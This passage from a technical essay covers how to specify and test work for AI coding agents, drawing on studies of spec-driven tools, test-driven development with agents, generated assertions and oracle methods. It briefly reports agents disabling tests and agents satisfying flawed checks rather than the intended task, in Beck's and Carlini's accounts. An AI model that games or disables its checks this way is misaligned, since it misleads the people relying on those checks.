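The properties have to be checked together, because a program that deleted every customer would satisfy the first and last. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (Marron, 2026) describes the same mistake with sorting, where people often require the output to be in order but forget to require that it contain the same numbers as the input. A single example of 3, 1, 2 becoming 1, 2, 3 is enough to make the intention clear. The merge properties also don't specify which record survives, so the examples for dates and ties are still necessary.

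Structural rules limit how the agent does the work or what else it touches. For example, a test can check the rule "Do not change the structure of the database" by comparing the table definitions before and after the merge. A criterion such as "the summary must be clear to support staff" needs judgement from a person, or from a model working from a rubric. Marking it as a judgement criterion prevents somebody from replacing it with a word count just because that is easy to test.

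### Tracing both ways

Numbering the sentences of the specification and putting each number beside the tests that check it shows which sentences are untested. If the specification includes "staff must be able to undo a merge" and no test undoes one, an agent can pass without providing the feature. A test left without a number is a hidden requirement. For example, a test for the message "2 records merged" will reject a program that prints "Merged 2 records", although nobody asked for either wording. The developer can add the missing sentence or delete the test, depending on whether anyone needs that exact message.

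A model can help with this comparison too. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) translates a sentence into a formula and the formula back into a sentence, then has a model check whether the second sentence leaves out or adds anything. Monperrus suggests a similar exercise on the finished code, going through each outside call and error condition to see whether the specification describes that behaviour.

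Tracing cannot find a requirement that is missing from both the prose and the tests. Marron starts with a payment function described only as transferring an amount from one account to another. The first revision requires a positive amount of at most $100. Later revisions replace the fixed limit with the user's own limit, restrict which account the function may access, and allow larger payments only after the user approves them. Marron notes that even the final version would allow the same payment to go through twice.

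### Scenarios people can read and machines can run

Behaviour-driven development, or BDD, puts the sentence and its test in the same place. Developers and their customers write scenarios in three parts: the starting situation, the event, and the outcome they expect. The usual format is called Gherkin. The rule about letter case might look like this:

```
Given a customer with the e-mail "ana@example.com", updated on 9 May
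And a customer with the e-mail "Ana@example.com", updated on 3 March
When the merge runs
Then only the record updated on 9 May remains
```

A programmer, or an agent, writes a short piece of code for each kind of line. The "Given" code creates a record, the "When" code calls the merge, and the "Then" code compares the result with the expected one. A tool runs the scenario by matching each line to its code. Someone in sales can read the scenario and object to it without knowing how to program.

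Eisele, in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, values this format because making a scenario run forces people to resolve some ambiguities before any agent starts work. Gherkin can still be vague. "Then the duplicates are merged" is a valid line, but it leaves all seven decisions to whoever writes the code behind it, and a reader who sees only the scenario won't know what that person decided. Eisele also considers BDD excessive for many small tasks, where a goal, a few examples, some acceptance criteria and a list of what not to do are usually enough. A merge that runs only once would be one of those tasks.

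### What spec-driven tools add

Spec-driven tools organise this work around documents that an agent helps to write. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, compared three of these tools and distinguished three levels of ambition. In spec-first work, the specification guides one task. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the specification and updates it as the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification and the tool generates the code.

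Amazon's Kiro was the simplest of the three tools. It produced one document each for requirements, design and tasks. Acceptance criteria were in given-when-then form, and each task listed the numbers of the requirements it served. GitHub's Spec Kit began with a "constitution" of principles for the whole project, then created specifications, plans and task lists, with checklists for each stage. Kiro and Spec Kit were both essentially spec-first. Tessl, then in private beta, was exploring the most ambitious level. It generated a code file from each specification and marked the file to show that people should not edit it.

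Böckeler found the process far too elaborate for small jobs. Kiro turned one small bug into 4 user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. Even with the extra text, agents did not always follow instructions. One mistook notes about existing classes for instructions and built the classes again. Tessl generated different code from the same specification on different runs. Böckeler compares this approach with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from formal models, which never caught on because the models were too restrictive. Böckeler worries that the new tools could combine that inflexibility with the unpredictability of language models.

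One engineer tried a few tasks in September 2025, and the tools have changed since. Broader evidence points to similar costs. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and an analysis of 266 active repositories, taken from more than 73,000 that contain specification files. Practitioners used the method mainly for new features. They reported more reliable agents but more time spent on planning and review. Many put implementation details in the specification. These details may help the agent, but they go out of date as the code changes. Interviewees said they compared the specification with the code mainly when they finished a change, and less often afterwards. The benefits and costs are self-reported, since the repositories contain no measure of effort.

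These tools have a more basic limitation when used to decide whether a task is done. A Kiro task can point to requirement 1.2 even if no test covers it, and Böckeler notes that a model interprets Spec Kit's checklists, so nothing guarantees that it will respect them. Lahiri likewise describes Spec Kit's specifications as informal and uncheckable. Some projects have added firmer controls. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions that an agent can ignore from mechanisms it cannot bypass, and mentions Spec Kit Agents, which adds validation scripts to each stage. A team that writes given-when-then criteria in one of these tools has done much of the work of writing tests, but it still has to make the criteria executable.

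### Settling ambiguity with tests

People often find it easier to judge an example than to notice what their own request leaves out. TiCoder, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), uses this. A model writes several candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, shows the user one test and asks whether it matches what they want. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test, and if the user says no, it discards those that pass.

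TiCoder prefers tests that divide the candidates evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

Suppose there are five candidate programs for the customer merge. Three merge "ana@" with "Ana@" and two don't, so a test of letter case scores 2/3, and either answer from the user removes at least two programs. All five programs pass a test with identical addresses, so that test scores 0, and the user never has to answer questions like it that wouldn't narrow the choice.

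Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this approach on 15 programmers, using a tool called TiCoder. Each did three short tasks, choosing the correct program from a set of suggestions or deciding that none was correct. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. When they first answered yes or no to two proposed tests, they were right 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. With a version in which they typed the expected output themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without TiCoder.

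Typing the answer was harder partly because people misread edge cases. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who was shown the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to type an answer put 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. The study was small and used single functions, whose results a person can work out in their head. In the customer merge, a person could check a proposed test with two records just as well, but not one with 2,000.

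An example checks one input, while a postcondition is an assertion about the output that must hold after every successful run. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models turn the comments that describe functions into postconditions, a task they called nl2postcond. One comment asked for a function that removes duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or removing every number that repeats. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function would return 1, 2, 3, 4 under the first reading and 1, 3, 4 under the second. GPT-4 wrote an assertion for each reading, so the programmer could pick the right one.

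On short Python problems, GPT-4 wrote assertions that accepted the correct program for up to 96% of problems and rejected up to 81% of faulty programs on average. According to Lahiri, generated assertions also caught 64 historical bugs in large Java projects, about one in eight of those in the benchmark.

Real projects have proved much harder. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested newer models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects. On a single attempt, GPT-5's assertions accepted the correct code 48.3% of the time, and only 25.5% of attempts also rejected every deliberately broken version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 62.9% and 20.7%. Most of the gaps that Zhang and Zhai examined came from checking too little about the returned value, for example its type but not the result of the calculation. Assertions were also often too strict. Of 50 sampled sets that rejected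 correct code, 34% enforced behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. In the customer merge, that could be an assertion that every customer has a phone number.

The most recent work combines prose with examples. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models translate programming problems into conditions in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Claude Opus 5 produced an acceptable specification on the first try for 57.7% of 300 problems. A much smaller model that the team had trained for the task reached 65.7%. On a separate benchmark, adding test cases to the prompt raised Claude Opus 5's score from 77.8% to 86.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 42.1% to 85.1%. Some of that gain may come from test cases in the prompt that the benchmark also uses for grading.

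Wang and colleagues also had a model write a second, executable version of each condition and proved that the two versions agreed. An expert who reviewed the 300 problems still found 9 in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding. If a model misreads "newest" as "created last", it can repeat the mistake in both versions, which will then agree, and only someone who knows what "newest" was supposed to mean will notice the error.

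### Why the prose should stay beside the check

A developer who has turned a description into tests might give the agent only the tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, measured how well that works. They wrote 20 vague descriptions, each compatible with two rules, such as keeping the first or the last of several tied values. A model received each description twice, with the same three inputs but with outputs that followed one rule the first time and the other rule the second.

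The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote a correct program for both rules in 65.8% of cases. It succeeded every time when a sentence stated the rule. When it had to infer the rules from tests, it followed one set 95.6% of the time and the other, which it rarely chose by default, 70.3% of the time. Liang and colleagues used fairly small open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger agents would probably infer more from examples. But examples can also be ambiguous. In the six customer records, a program that settles ties by keeping the last record in the list would pass, because the list happens to be in order of customer number. Stating the tie-breaking rule in a sentence would remove the ambiguity.

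Tests that catch more mistakes also don't necessarily make better instructions. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught many faulty programs with sets that caught few. The better sets caught 30.3 percentage points more faults in new programs, but showing them to a model changed its success rate by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

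Formal conditions can be an even worse substitute for prose. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with an ordinary description and a formal specification for Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Models wrote code from the description, the specification or both.

| Model | Prose only | Formal specification only | Both |
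|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 77.44% | 84.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 77.24% | 80.62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 80.62% | 89.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 82.01% | 83.80% |

All ten models did best with prose alone, and adding a correct and precise specification to the prose made them worse. Xie and colleagues attribute this to training, in which models have seen far more problems described in ordinary language than formal specifications paired with code. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the program, which then failed to compile. They also turned conditions such as "for all pairs of positions" directly into loops over every pair, which were too slow. Claude Opus 4.7 timed out on 42 problems when it had both inputs, which explains about 4 of the 15 points it lost.

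The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of prose. The problems are public, so models may have seen the descriptions and their solutions in training, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts also differed. With prose alone, models had to write a Rust program, while in the other two settings they had to write a Verus program that included the specification, which made syntax errors more likely. The result also does not apply directly to ordinary tests, which are usually written in a language the model knows well. The result is still a good reason to give the agent the prose and run the formal conditions separately as a check.

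For the customer merge, the prose should contain the rules and anything tests can't express. It could explain that customers log in with their e-mail address, that two people may have the same name, and that staff will sort out by hand any records without an address. These explanations also help in cases nobody thought to test. If one record contains "ana@example.com" and another has the same address followed by a space, an agent that knows customers log in with their address can work out that both records belong to Ana.

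## Having tests written before the code, and by whom

In test-driven generation, the tests are written first and the agent then writes code until they pass. The idea comes from test-driven development (TDD), a way of programming by hand that Kent Beck was demonstrating to colleagues by 1995 and later made popular with a book. Many programmers now tell their agents to work this way. How much it helps seems to depend more on who decides what the tests should expect than on whether the tests come first.

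### One failing test at a time

Beck (2023), in *Canon TDD*, describes the method as a loop around a list of cases. Applied by an agent to the customer merge, it would go roughly like this:

1. List the cases to cover, such as identical addresses, addresses that differ only in letter case, missing addresses and equal dates.
2. Write a test for one case, for example that "ana@example.com" and "Ana@example.com" leave a single record.
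3. Run the test and confirm that it fails.
4. Write just enough code to make it pass.
5. Run all the tests so far. If any fail, read the errors, repair the code and run them again.
6. Tidy the code if it needs it, then take the next case from the list.

Programmers call a failing test red and a passing one green, so the loop is also called "red/green". The red step is meant to show that the test can fail, which is also why SWE-bench ran its tests before and after each fix. But a failure doesn't show that the test is right. Before the merge function exists, every test of it fails, including one that expects the wrong record to survive, so somebody has to read why the test failed.

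Beck warns against turning the whole list into tests at the start, because getting the first one to pass may change a decision that the others rely on. He also warns against pasting the program's output into a test as the expected value, which he says "defeats double checking", because the pasted value only repeats what the code already does.

Birgitta Böckeler works at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Böckeler (2026), in *TDD inside the agent loop*, distinguishes three ways of dividing the work:

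- **A person writes the tests**, or describes scenarios that the agent turns into tests, and the agent writes the code.
- **A person approves the tests.** The agent writes a failing test, the person confirms that it asks for the right thing, and the agent then writes the code.
- **The agent does both**, and nobody looks at the tests before the code exists.

Böckeler considers the last of these by far the most common. It also suits teams that hand most of their programming to agents, because a person could hardly approve every test at that volume. Osmani (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the team that develops Claude Code.

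### What practitioners have found

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recommends the phrase "Use red/green TDD" as a short way to get better results from a coding agent. He bases this on experience, and other experienced people recommend the opposite.

Beck's own work with an agent illustrates what supporters of the method have in mind. In *Augmented Coding* (2025), Beck describes spending about four weeks on a library for B+ trees, which databases use to keep large numbers of keys in order. The first two attempts became so complicated that the agent could make no more progress. For the third, Beck kept a file of tests to write. Each time Beck typed "go", the agent was to write the next test and add only enough code to make it pass. Beck watched the results and chose some of the next steps, such as a test that added the keys in reverse order. The warning signs Beck looked for were the agent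 repeating itself, adding features nobody had asked for, or disabling tests.

When work on the Rust version stalled, the agent wrote a Python version for the same tests and later translated it back into Rust. Beck was pleased with its correctness and speed, but less pleased with the code quality. This was one project with no comparison, and Beck was watching the design more closely as well as insisting on tests. The project supports having a person choose and inspect the tests, but it provides little evidence of what an agent would do with the same instructions if left alone.

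In Fakhoury and colleagues' 2024 experiment, programmers picked the right program far more often after approving or rejecting proposed tests, which also supports involving a person. But the programs were already written, so the study did not measure whether an agent writes better code when the tests come first.

Adam Tornhill, the founder of the code analysis company CodeScene, used test-driven development (TDD) for 25 years and taught courses in it. In *Practices I Abandoned with Agents*, Tornhill (2026) recalls finishing a radar simulation early with the help of TDD and hearing that it "just worked" at the customer's site, where the team had set aside two weeks for integration. In September 2025, Tornhill began working with agents in the same way, taking small steps with a passing test after each. This worked but brought no real benefit, except perhaps faster coding. Tornhill sees TDD mainly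 as a way to design software in steps sized for human thinking, and no longer uses it with agents.

Böckeler tested whether TDD helps when the agent does everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three tasks of different sizes, with detailed TDD instructions in some runs and none in others. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without being told how Sonnet had produced them. It usually ranked those written without TDD higher. A TDD solution came first once, after Böckeler changed the instructions to emphasize design more, but another run with the same instructions came last in that batch.

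On the medium task, the TDD runs produced between 25 and 51 tests, against 75 and 107 for the two runs without TDD. Böckeler also measured mutation scores, the share of small deliberate faults in the code that the tests catch, and found no meaningful difference. The TDD runs used roughly 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens. The price difference was smaller, because many of the extra tokens came from the agent rereading earlier parts of the conversation, which costs less.

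Böckeler asked Opus to look for an explanation in the records of the runs. Without TDD, Sonnet had planned the data types, edge cases and structure before writing anything. With TDD, it tended to keep whatever structure suited the first test, and it never built behaviour that it hadn't thought to test. This explanation is plausible, but the trial was tiny. All three rounds on the medium task used the same two non-TDD solutions for comparison, so if those two happened to be unusually good, they would have won every round. Böckeler presents the results as hypotheses and has stopped telling agents to write tests first until there is better evidence for doing so.

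### Thirty ways to ask an agent for correct code

A much larger experiment covers the same arrangement, in which the agent writes both the tests and the code. For *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), the software engineer Dan Luu had Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd, a widely used compression format, from the text of its published standard. Luu tried 26 prompts that differed only in what they added to the task. Most named a technique or tool, such as "Use test-driven development", one said "Make no mistakes" as a joke, and the default prompt added nothing. Luu also tried four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load when needed. Each of these 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at a higher setting, about 4,800 in all. A run counted as fully correct only if the program passed every hidden test.

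Luu had predicted, with 55% confidence, that TDD would do worse than the other conditions, and it did. The default prompt scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, but Luu found no difference in the agents' behaviour and attributes the gap to chance. The exact order of the conditions means little. If the true success rate is 63%, the score from 80 runs will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of many conditions ranked next to each other.

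Most of the instructions didn't help because agents told to use a particular technique mostly wrote the ordinary tests they would have written anyway and added a superficial use of the technique. In 63 of 160 runs with QuickCheck, a tool that tries a property on many random inputs, the agents checked only one property. Some agents using Verus, a proof tool for Rust, proved statements that merely repeated their own assumptions.

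Telling the agents to use TDD changed their behaviour more than most instructions did, but most of them still didn't follow it. In 67 of the 160 runs with this instruction, the agent had at least one failing test before it wrote a substantial amount of code, which never happened under the default prompt. Only a few agents worked in the small steps that Beck describes. People aren't necessarily better at this. The online course page *What is TDD* cites a 2017 study in which only 12% of the developers who claimed to use TDD followed it. Luu's result is therefore much weaker evidence about TDD itself than about the effect of telling an agent to use it.

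The TDD agents wrote about twice as many tests as the default agents, the reverse of what happened in Böckeler's trial, and their programs were still worse. Many of the tests couldn't detect the mistakes that the agents were likely to make. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, but agents often tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still pass. Zstd also requires the program to read some bits in the opposite order from how it wrote them. Agents often got this wrong and tested it with a sequence that reads the same in both directions.

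In the customer merge, the equivalent would be a test with two Anas whose records have the same phone number and date. The test would show that one record remained but not whether it was the right one.

When Luu told agents to use Rust's built-in test tools, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort and 25% more at the higher setting, but their code was no more correct. They were also just as likely to write tests that passed only if the code behaved wrongly. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu that writing tests first may make such problems harder to avoid, because before the code exists, its author knows less about which parts will be difficult and so tends to test the easy parts.

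Results for one of the four skills also hint that the TDD instruction did harm. The skill came from a popular collection and told agents to write failing tests first. Its overall score was nearly as good as the default prompt's. But in 7 runs the agent never opened the skill file, in 9 it opened the file late and barely used it, and all 16 of these runs were fully correct. Among the agents that did use the skill, those that read it earlier did worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because Luu noticed the pattern after the fact and agents that skip such a file may differ in other ways. Still, an average over 160 runs can make instructions look effective even when the successful agents ignored them.

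### The same experiment with a stronger model

Luu later repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* reports that almost every condition now produced a fully correct Zstd program almost every time.

| Model and effort | Fully correct | Cost per run | Cost per fully correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | about 63% | $3.50 | about $5.60 |
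| GPT-5.6 Sol, higher | about 77% | $5.50 | about $7.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | over 99% | $1.00 | about $1.00 |

The figures are averages over the conditions. Changing the model improved results far more than any instruction had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used the techniques better. Most of the random inputs GPT-5.6 Sol generated were invalid, and the program rejected them immediately. Astra generated structured inputs that reached more of the code and found real bugs. But because nearly every run now succeeded, the Zstd task could no longer show whether better testing led to better programs.

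Luu therefore moved on to harder tasks. One, which had been too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, was to implement IMAP, the standard that mail programs use to read messages on a server. Astra attempted it 80 times per condition, and the default prompt again did well. Some other conditions gave correct results somewhat more often but cost more.

The other task was to reimplement Pandoc, a program that converts documents between dozens of formats. No condition reached full correctness, even after about 14 rounds, so Luu compared the share of tests that the programs passed. Many techniques now did better than the default prompt, but TDD again did worse. Agents with property-testing tools finally wrote property tests. Agents told to compare the outputs of different programs seemed to examine the required behaviour more closely than others did.

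Pandoc also had two sets of tests, one visible to the agents and one held out. Compared with the default, the TDD programs did worse on the held-out tests than expected from their scores on the visible ones. Working test by test may encourage an agent to satisfy the tests it has and neglect the general rule, which would explain the gap. But agents told to use Rust's built-in tools also wrote many small tests and showed no such gap, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

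Luu cautions that the Pandoc results come from only 25 runs per condition, which already cost about $90,000 at list prices. The default runs may have been unlucky, and small changes in a prompt's wording can make a large difference. Luu would want at least 100 times as many runs to answer the open questions properly. Naming a technique in the prompt seems unnecessary for a task that the model can nearly always do. It may now be worth trying for a large and difficult task, though TDD is not the technique to start with.

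### Tests that copy the code

In Böckeler's trial, the program had to turn raw records into a financial report. One of the TDD solutions added the number of employees to a total in dollars, and the agent had also written a test that required this. Other tests computed the expected answer by running the program's own code again. Writing the test first did not prevent either mistake, presumably because the same model had already planned the code when it wrote the test.

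Most earlier research on generated tests could not measure this problem. Two benchmarks from 2024, SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench Verified, gave a model a bug report and the project's code. They counted the test it wrote as successful if the test failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards. The fix was the only correct program the test had to accept, so a test could depend on an irrelevant detail of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and still count as a success.

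*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to expose such tests. In each of its 291 tasks, drawn from 13 Python projects, an agent receives one requirement in ordinary language, the project's code and a reference solution. The agent must write a validation harness, made up of test inputs and checks that can assess the program's behaviour on any valid input. It is told to follow the requirement rather than the reference solution, which may be wrong.

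Zhong and colleagues then run the checks on three kinds of program. The first is the project's own code, which meets the requirement. The second contains a deliberate violation of the requirement. The rest are valid alternatives, which meet the requirement but differ from the project's code in ways the requirement doesn't restrict. A harness counts as faithful if it rejects the program with the violation and accepts all the others.

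Suppose the requirement is that two customer records count as duplicates when their addresses differ only in letter case. A lazily written check could compare the program's entire output with the reference solution's, which would reject a program that ignores letter case correctly but returns the customers in a different order. A check that matches the requirement would count only the records left for each address, with order tested separately.

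The results below are for harnesses written with a correct reference solution in view.

| Agent and model | Rejected the violation | Rejected a valid program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most violations, but it also rejected valid programs more often than GLM-5.3, so the two were about equally faithful. The violations were hard to catch because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that the project's existing tests had missed, so catching 65% to 82% of them is quite good.

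One task, from the astronomy library astropy, requires a function to raise an error for any value other than an empty value, a piece of text or a cosmological model. The faulty version also accepted numbers, a case the existing tests did not cover. Codex wrote a harness that determined from each input whether the requirement called for an error, and checked for one only if it did. Many of the other harnesses also checked for things their requirements did not call for.

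Better inputs alone would not have fixed most of the failures. Zhong and colleagues took the harnesses that had missed a violation and reran them with inputs known to expose it, where those inputs fitted the harness. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about three quarters of the missed violations still went undetected because the checks were too weak. Checks that were too strict accounted for 42% to 60% of each agent's failures.

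For the figures on rejected valid programs, Zhong and colleagues made the valid alternatives by reusing programs that violate a different requirement of the same feature. A full set of tests ought to reject those programs anyway, so a check that rejects one for the wrong reason does less damage than the word "valid" suggests. The agent would mostly look for the fault in the wrong place. On a subset of 100 tasks, the checks rejected the project's own code in only 0% to 15% of cases. However, a check that depends on irrelevant details will also reject some fully correct programs, and the benchmark contains only one of those per task.

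Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 100 tasks with the faulty program as the reference, so the agents had to write checks for a requirement while looking at code that violated it.

| Model | Faithful | Rejected the violation | Rejected the project's correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
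| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |

Every model's faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. The models erred in different ways when their checks failed on the code they were shown. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the check as faulty, so many of their harnesses accepted the violation. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the code as faulty and continued to catch the violation, but their checks also enforced conditions that were not in the requirement, so they often rejected the correct program.

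Something similar happens when an agent writes a feature and then writes tests for it. Tests that copy correct code do limited harm until someone rewrites that code. But if the code is wrong, the tests may pass only while the mistake remains, as in Farley's tax example, and a later agent that fixes it may put it back when the tests fail.

These results support writing tests before there is any code to copy, but only indirectly. All the agents in SpecGuardBench saw an implementation, so it is unknown how much better they would have done without it. Böckeler's trial suggests that writing the tests first is not enough when one agent writes both the tests and the code in the same session. Having a separate agent write the tests from the prose alone might help more, though Luu's results give little reason to expect it. Runs in which agents had a second agent audit their Zstd programs scored worse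 than the other audited runs, but those agents may have asked for help because they were already struggling.

### Choosing inputs and deciding answers

Kreinin's point and the SpecGuardBench results seem to conflict. Someone who has seen the code knows where it is likely to break, but is also tempted to accept its behavior as correct. However, the agent can choose the test inputs after reading the code, while the expected answers come from the specification or a person.

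In the customer merge, an agent might read the finished code and notice that it sorts the records by date before removing duplicates. That makes equal dates a risky case, so the agent proposes a test with two records updated on 7 June and asks the developer which one to keep. The developer can answer in a few seconds without reading any code. If the agent instead takes the expected result from the program's own output, the test will pass even if the program is wrong.

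Asking about every test would take too long, so a team needs a way to concentrate on the ones that matter. Böckeler has been trying a method called approved scenarios, which the programmer Ivett Ördög advocates. A small tool built for the application shows what the program does in each scenario, in a form a person can easily judge. Once the person approves a result, the tool freezes it, and if a later change produces a different result, the person has to approve the new one. An agent can do all the programming between approvals. For the rest of the tests, Böckeler uses mutation testing to check whether they catch faults, and doesn't mind what order the agent wrote them in.

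Luu's own skill, which took a couple of minutes to write, suggests what to ask of an agent choosing its own tests. It told the agent to list the likely mistakes and the other plausible readings of the standard before writing any code, and to pick examples where these would give different results. It scored higher than the other 29 conditions in the first Zstd experiment, though the lead may have been luck. The agents also ignored much of the skill, and almost never followed its instruction to work out answers again in a fresh session. In one run where the agent did follow it, the agent correctly identified the reversed bits as a risk but then tested them with another sequence that reads the same both ways.

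A developer can look for this kind of fault without understanding the rest of the test. If swapping two input values would leave the expected output unchanged, the test cannot detect a program that mixes them up. Giving the two Anas different phone numbers and dates takes a minute and shows which record survived.

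## Checking results when nobody has the expected answer

A developer can work out in a few seconds which of two Anas should survive a merge. Nobody is going to do that for 200,000 customers, and nobody could write out by hand the machine code that a compiler ought to produce. There are four common ways to get an oracle without working out each answer:

- Differential testing runs a second program on the same input and compares the results. A shop could run its new customer merge beside the old script it replaces.
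- A conformance suite is a public set of tests for a shared standard, such as a programming language or a file format. Somebody else has already worked out the answers.
- Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks each output against a property, such as "no two records share an e-mail address".
- Metamorphic testing runs the program on two related inputs and checks how the outputs are related. Since sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*, a program that gives clearly different values for 1.234 and π − 1.234 is wrong, even if nobody knows the sine of 1.234.

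### Comparing with another program

The second program can be slow, as long as it is right. The programmer known as matklad recommends writing a simple, slow version of an algorithm to test the fast one. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) works through a fault in a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern was "any character followed by abb, or else a single b". In the text "zabb", the library should have matched all four letters, but it returned only "b". Another programmer's fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many random inputs, had missed the fault because it had no oracle. The library didn't crash, and "b" looks like a reasonable answer. matklad's own fuzzer found this fault and another, though matklad knew in advance what to look for.

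When two programs disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong, but somebody has to find out which. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) compared two model checkers for TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. Model checkers search such a description for situations that break a stated rule. Konnov's program generated about 20 million descriptions and compared the two tools' verdicts on them. The project found 110 problems in these and related tools, including 22 wrong verdicts. In one disagreement, part of one tool rounded −7 divided by 2 towards zero, which gives −3, while rounding down gives −4. Deciding which was right required consulting the definition of TLA+.

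Differential testing cannot detect a mistake if both programs make the same one. Konnov found an edge case in TLA+, involving functions to or from an empty set, where both tools were wrong but in different ways, so their verdicts could still differ. Two programs written by the same model are more likely to share a mistake, as Wang and colleagues' paired conditions sometimes did.

The specification must also require a single answer. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so two correct compilers may treat them differently. Random testing of compilers therefore needs programs that avoid undefined behaviour, as Regehr and Livinskii point out in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*.

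### Suites, properties and relations

A conformance suite saves the most work where one exists, but people write them only for standards that enough people share. The C compiler GCC has a suite called the torture tests, and NVIDIA developed one for TLA+ tools to qualify them for automotive use. No suite exists for one shop's rules about customer records. A suite also misses any situation its writers didn't think of, and a developer who works only on the failing tests can end up with a program that fits the suite better than it fits the standard.

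Property-based testing can test situations that nobody thought of, but it needs a good generator as well as good properties. Suppose a generator for the customer merge makes up addresses of eight random letters, all at the same mail provider. Only about one in 42 million lists of 100 customers would contain a duplicate, so a merge that did nothing would pass. If the generator instead picks from five addresses and varies the capitals, every list of six or more customers contains a duplicate. Property-based testing cannot detect faults that occur only on inputs the generator never produces, or faults that no property covers.

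Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen proposed in 1998, needs even less knowledge of the right answer. Shuffling the list of customers, for example, should not change the result of the merge. This test catches the earlier program that settled ties by keeping the last record in the list. It does not catch a merge that always keeps the oldest record, because that program makes the same mistake in any order. Similarly, a program that returns twice the sine passes a test that compares its results for *x* and π − *x*.

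The methods are easy to combine. Konnov's program also rewrote TLA+ descriptions into equivalent ones and checked that the verdict stayed the same, which exposed a fault in one of the tools. It could build a description from a random graph of situations, then use the graph to predict which rules the description should break.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes the best-known attempt to run agents against checks like these. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write the compiler in Rust without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom.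 It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests.

Each agent worked in a loop that gave it a new task as soon as it finished the last. Carlini wanted the check to be "nearly perfect" because agents working alone try to pass whatever check they are given, and if it had a gap they would solve the wrong problem. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. This included collecting good test suites, writing build scripts for open-source programs, and adding tests after noticing what the agents got wrong. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check to block changes that did this. Full test runs took too long, so there was also a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so that an agent could recognise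 its own regressions.

The suites worked well while there were hundreds of separate failures, because each agent could take a different one. The Linux kernel was a single enormous test, so all 16 agents would hit the same fault, fix it, and overwrite one another's fixes.

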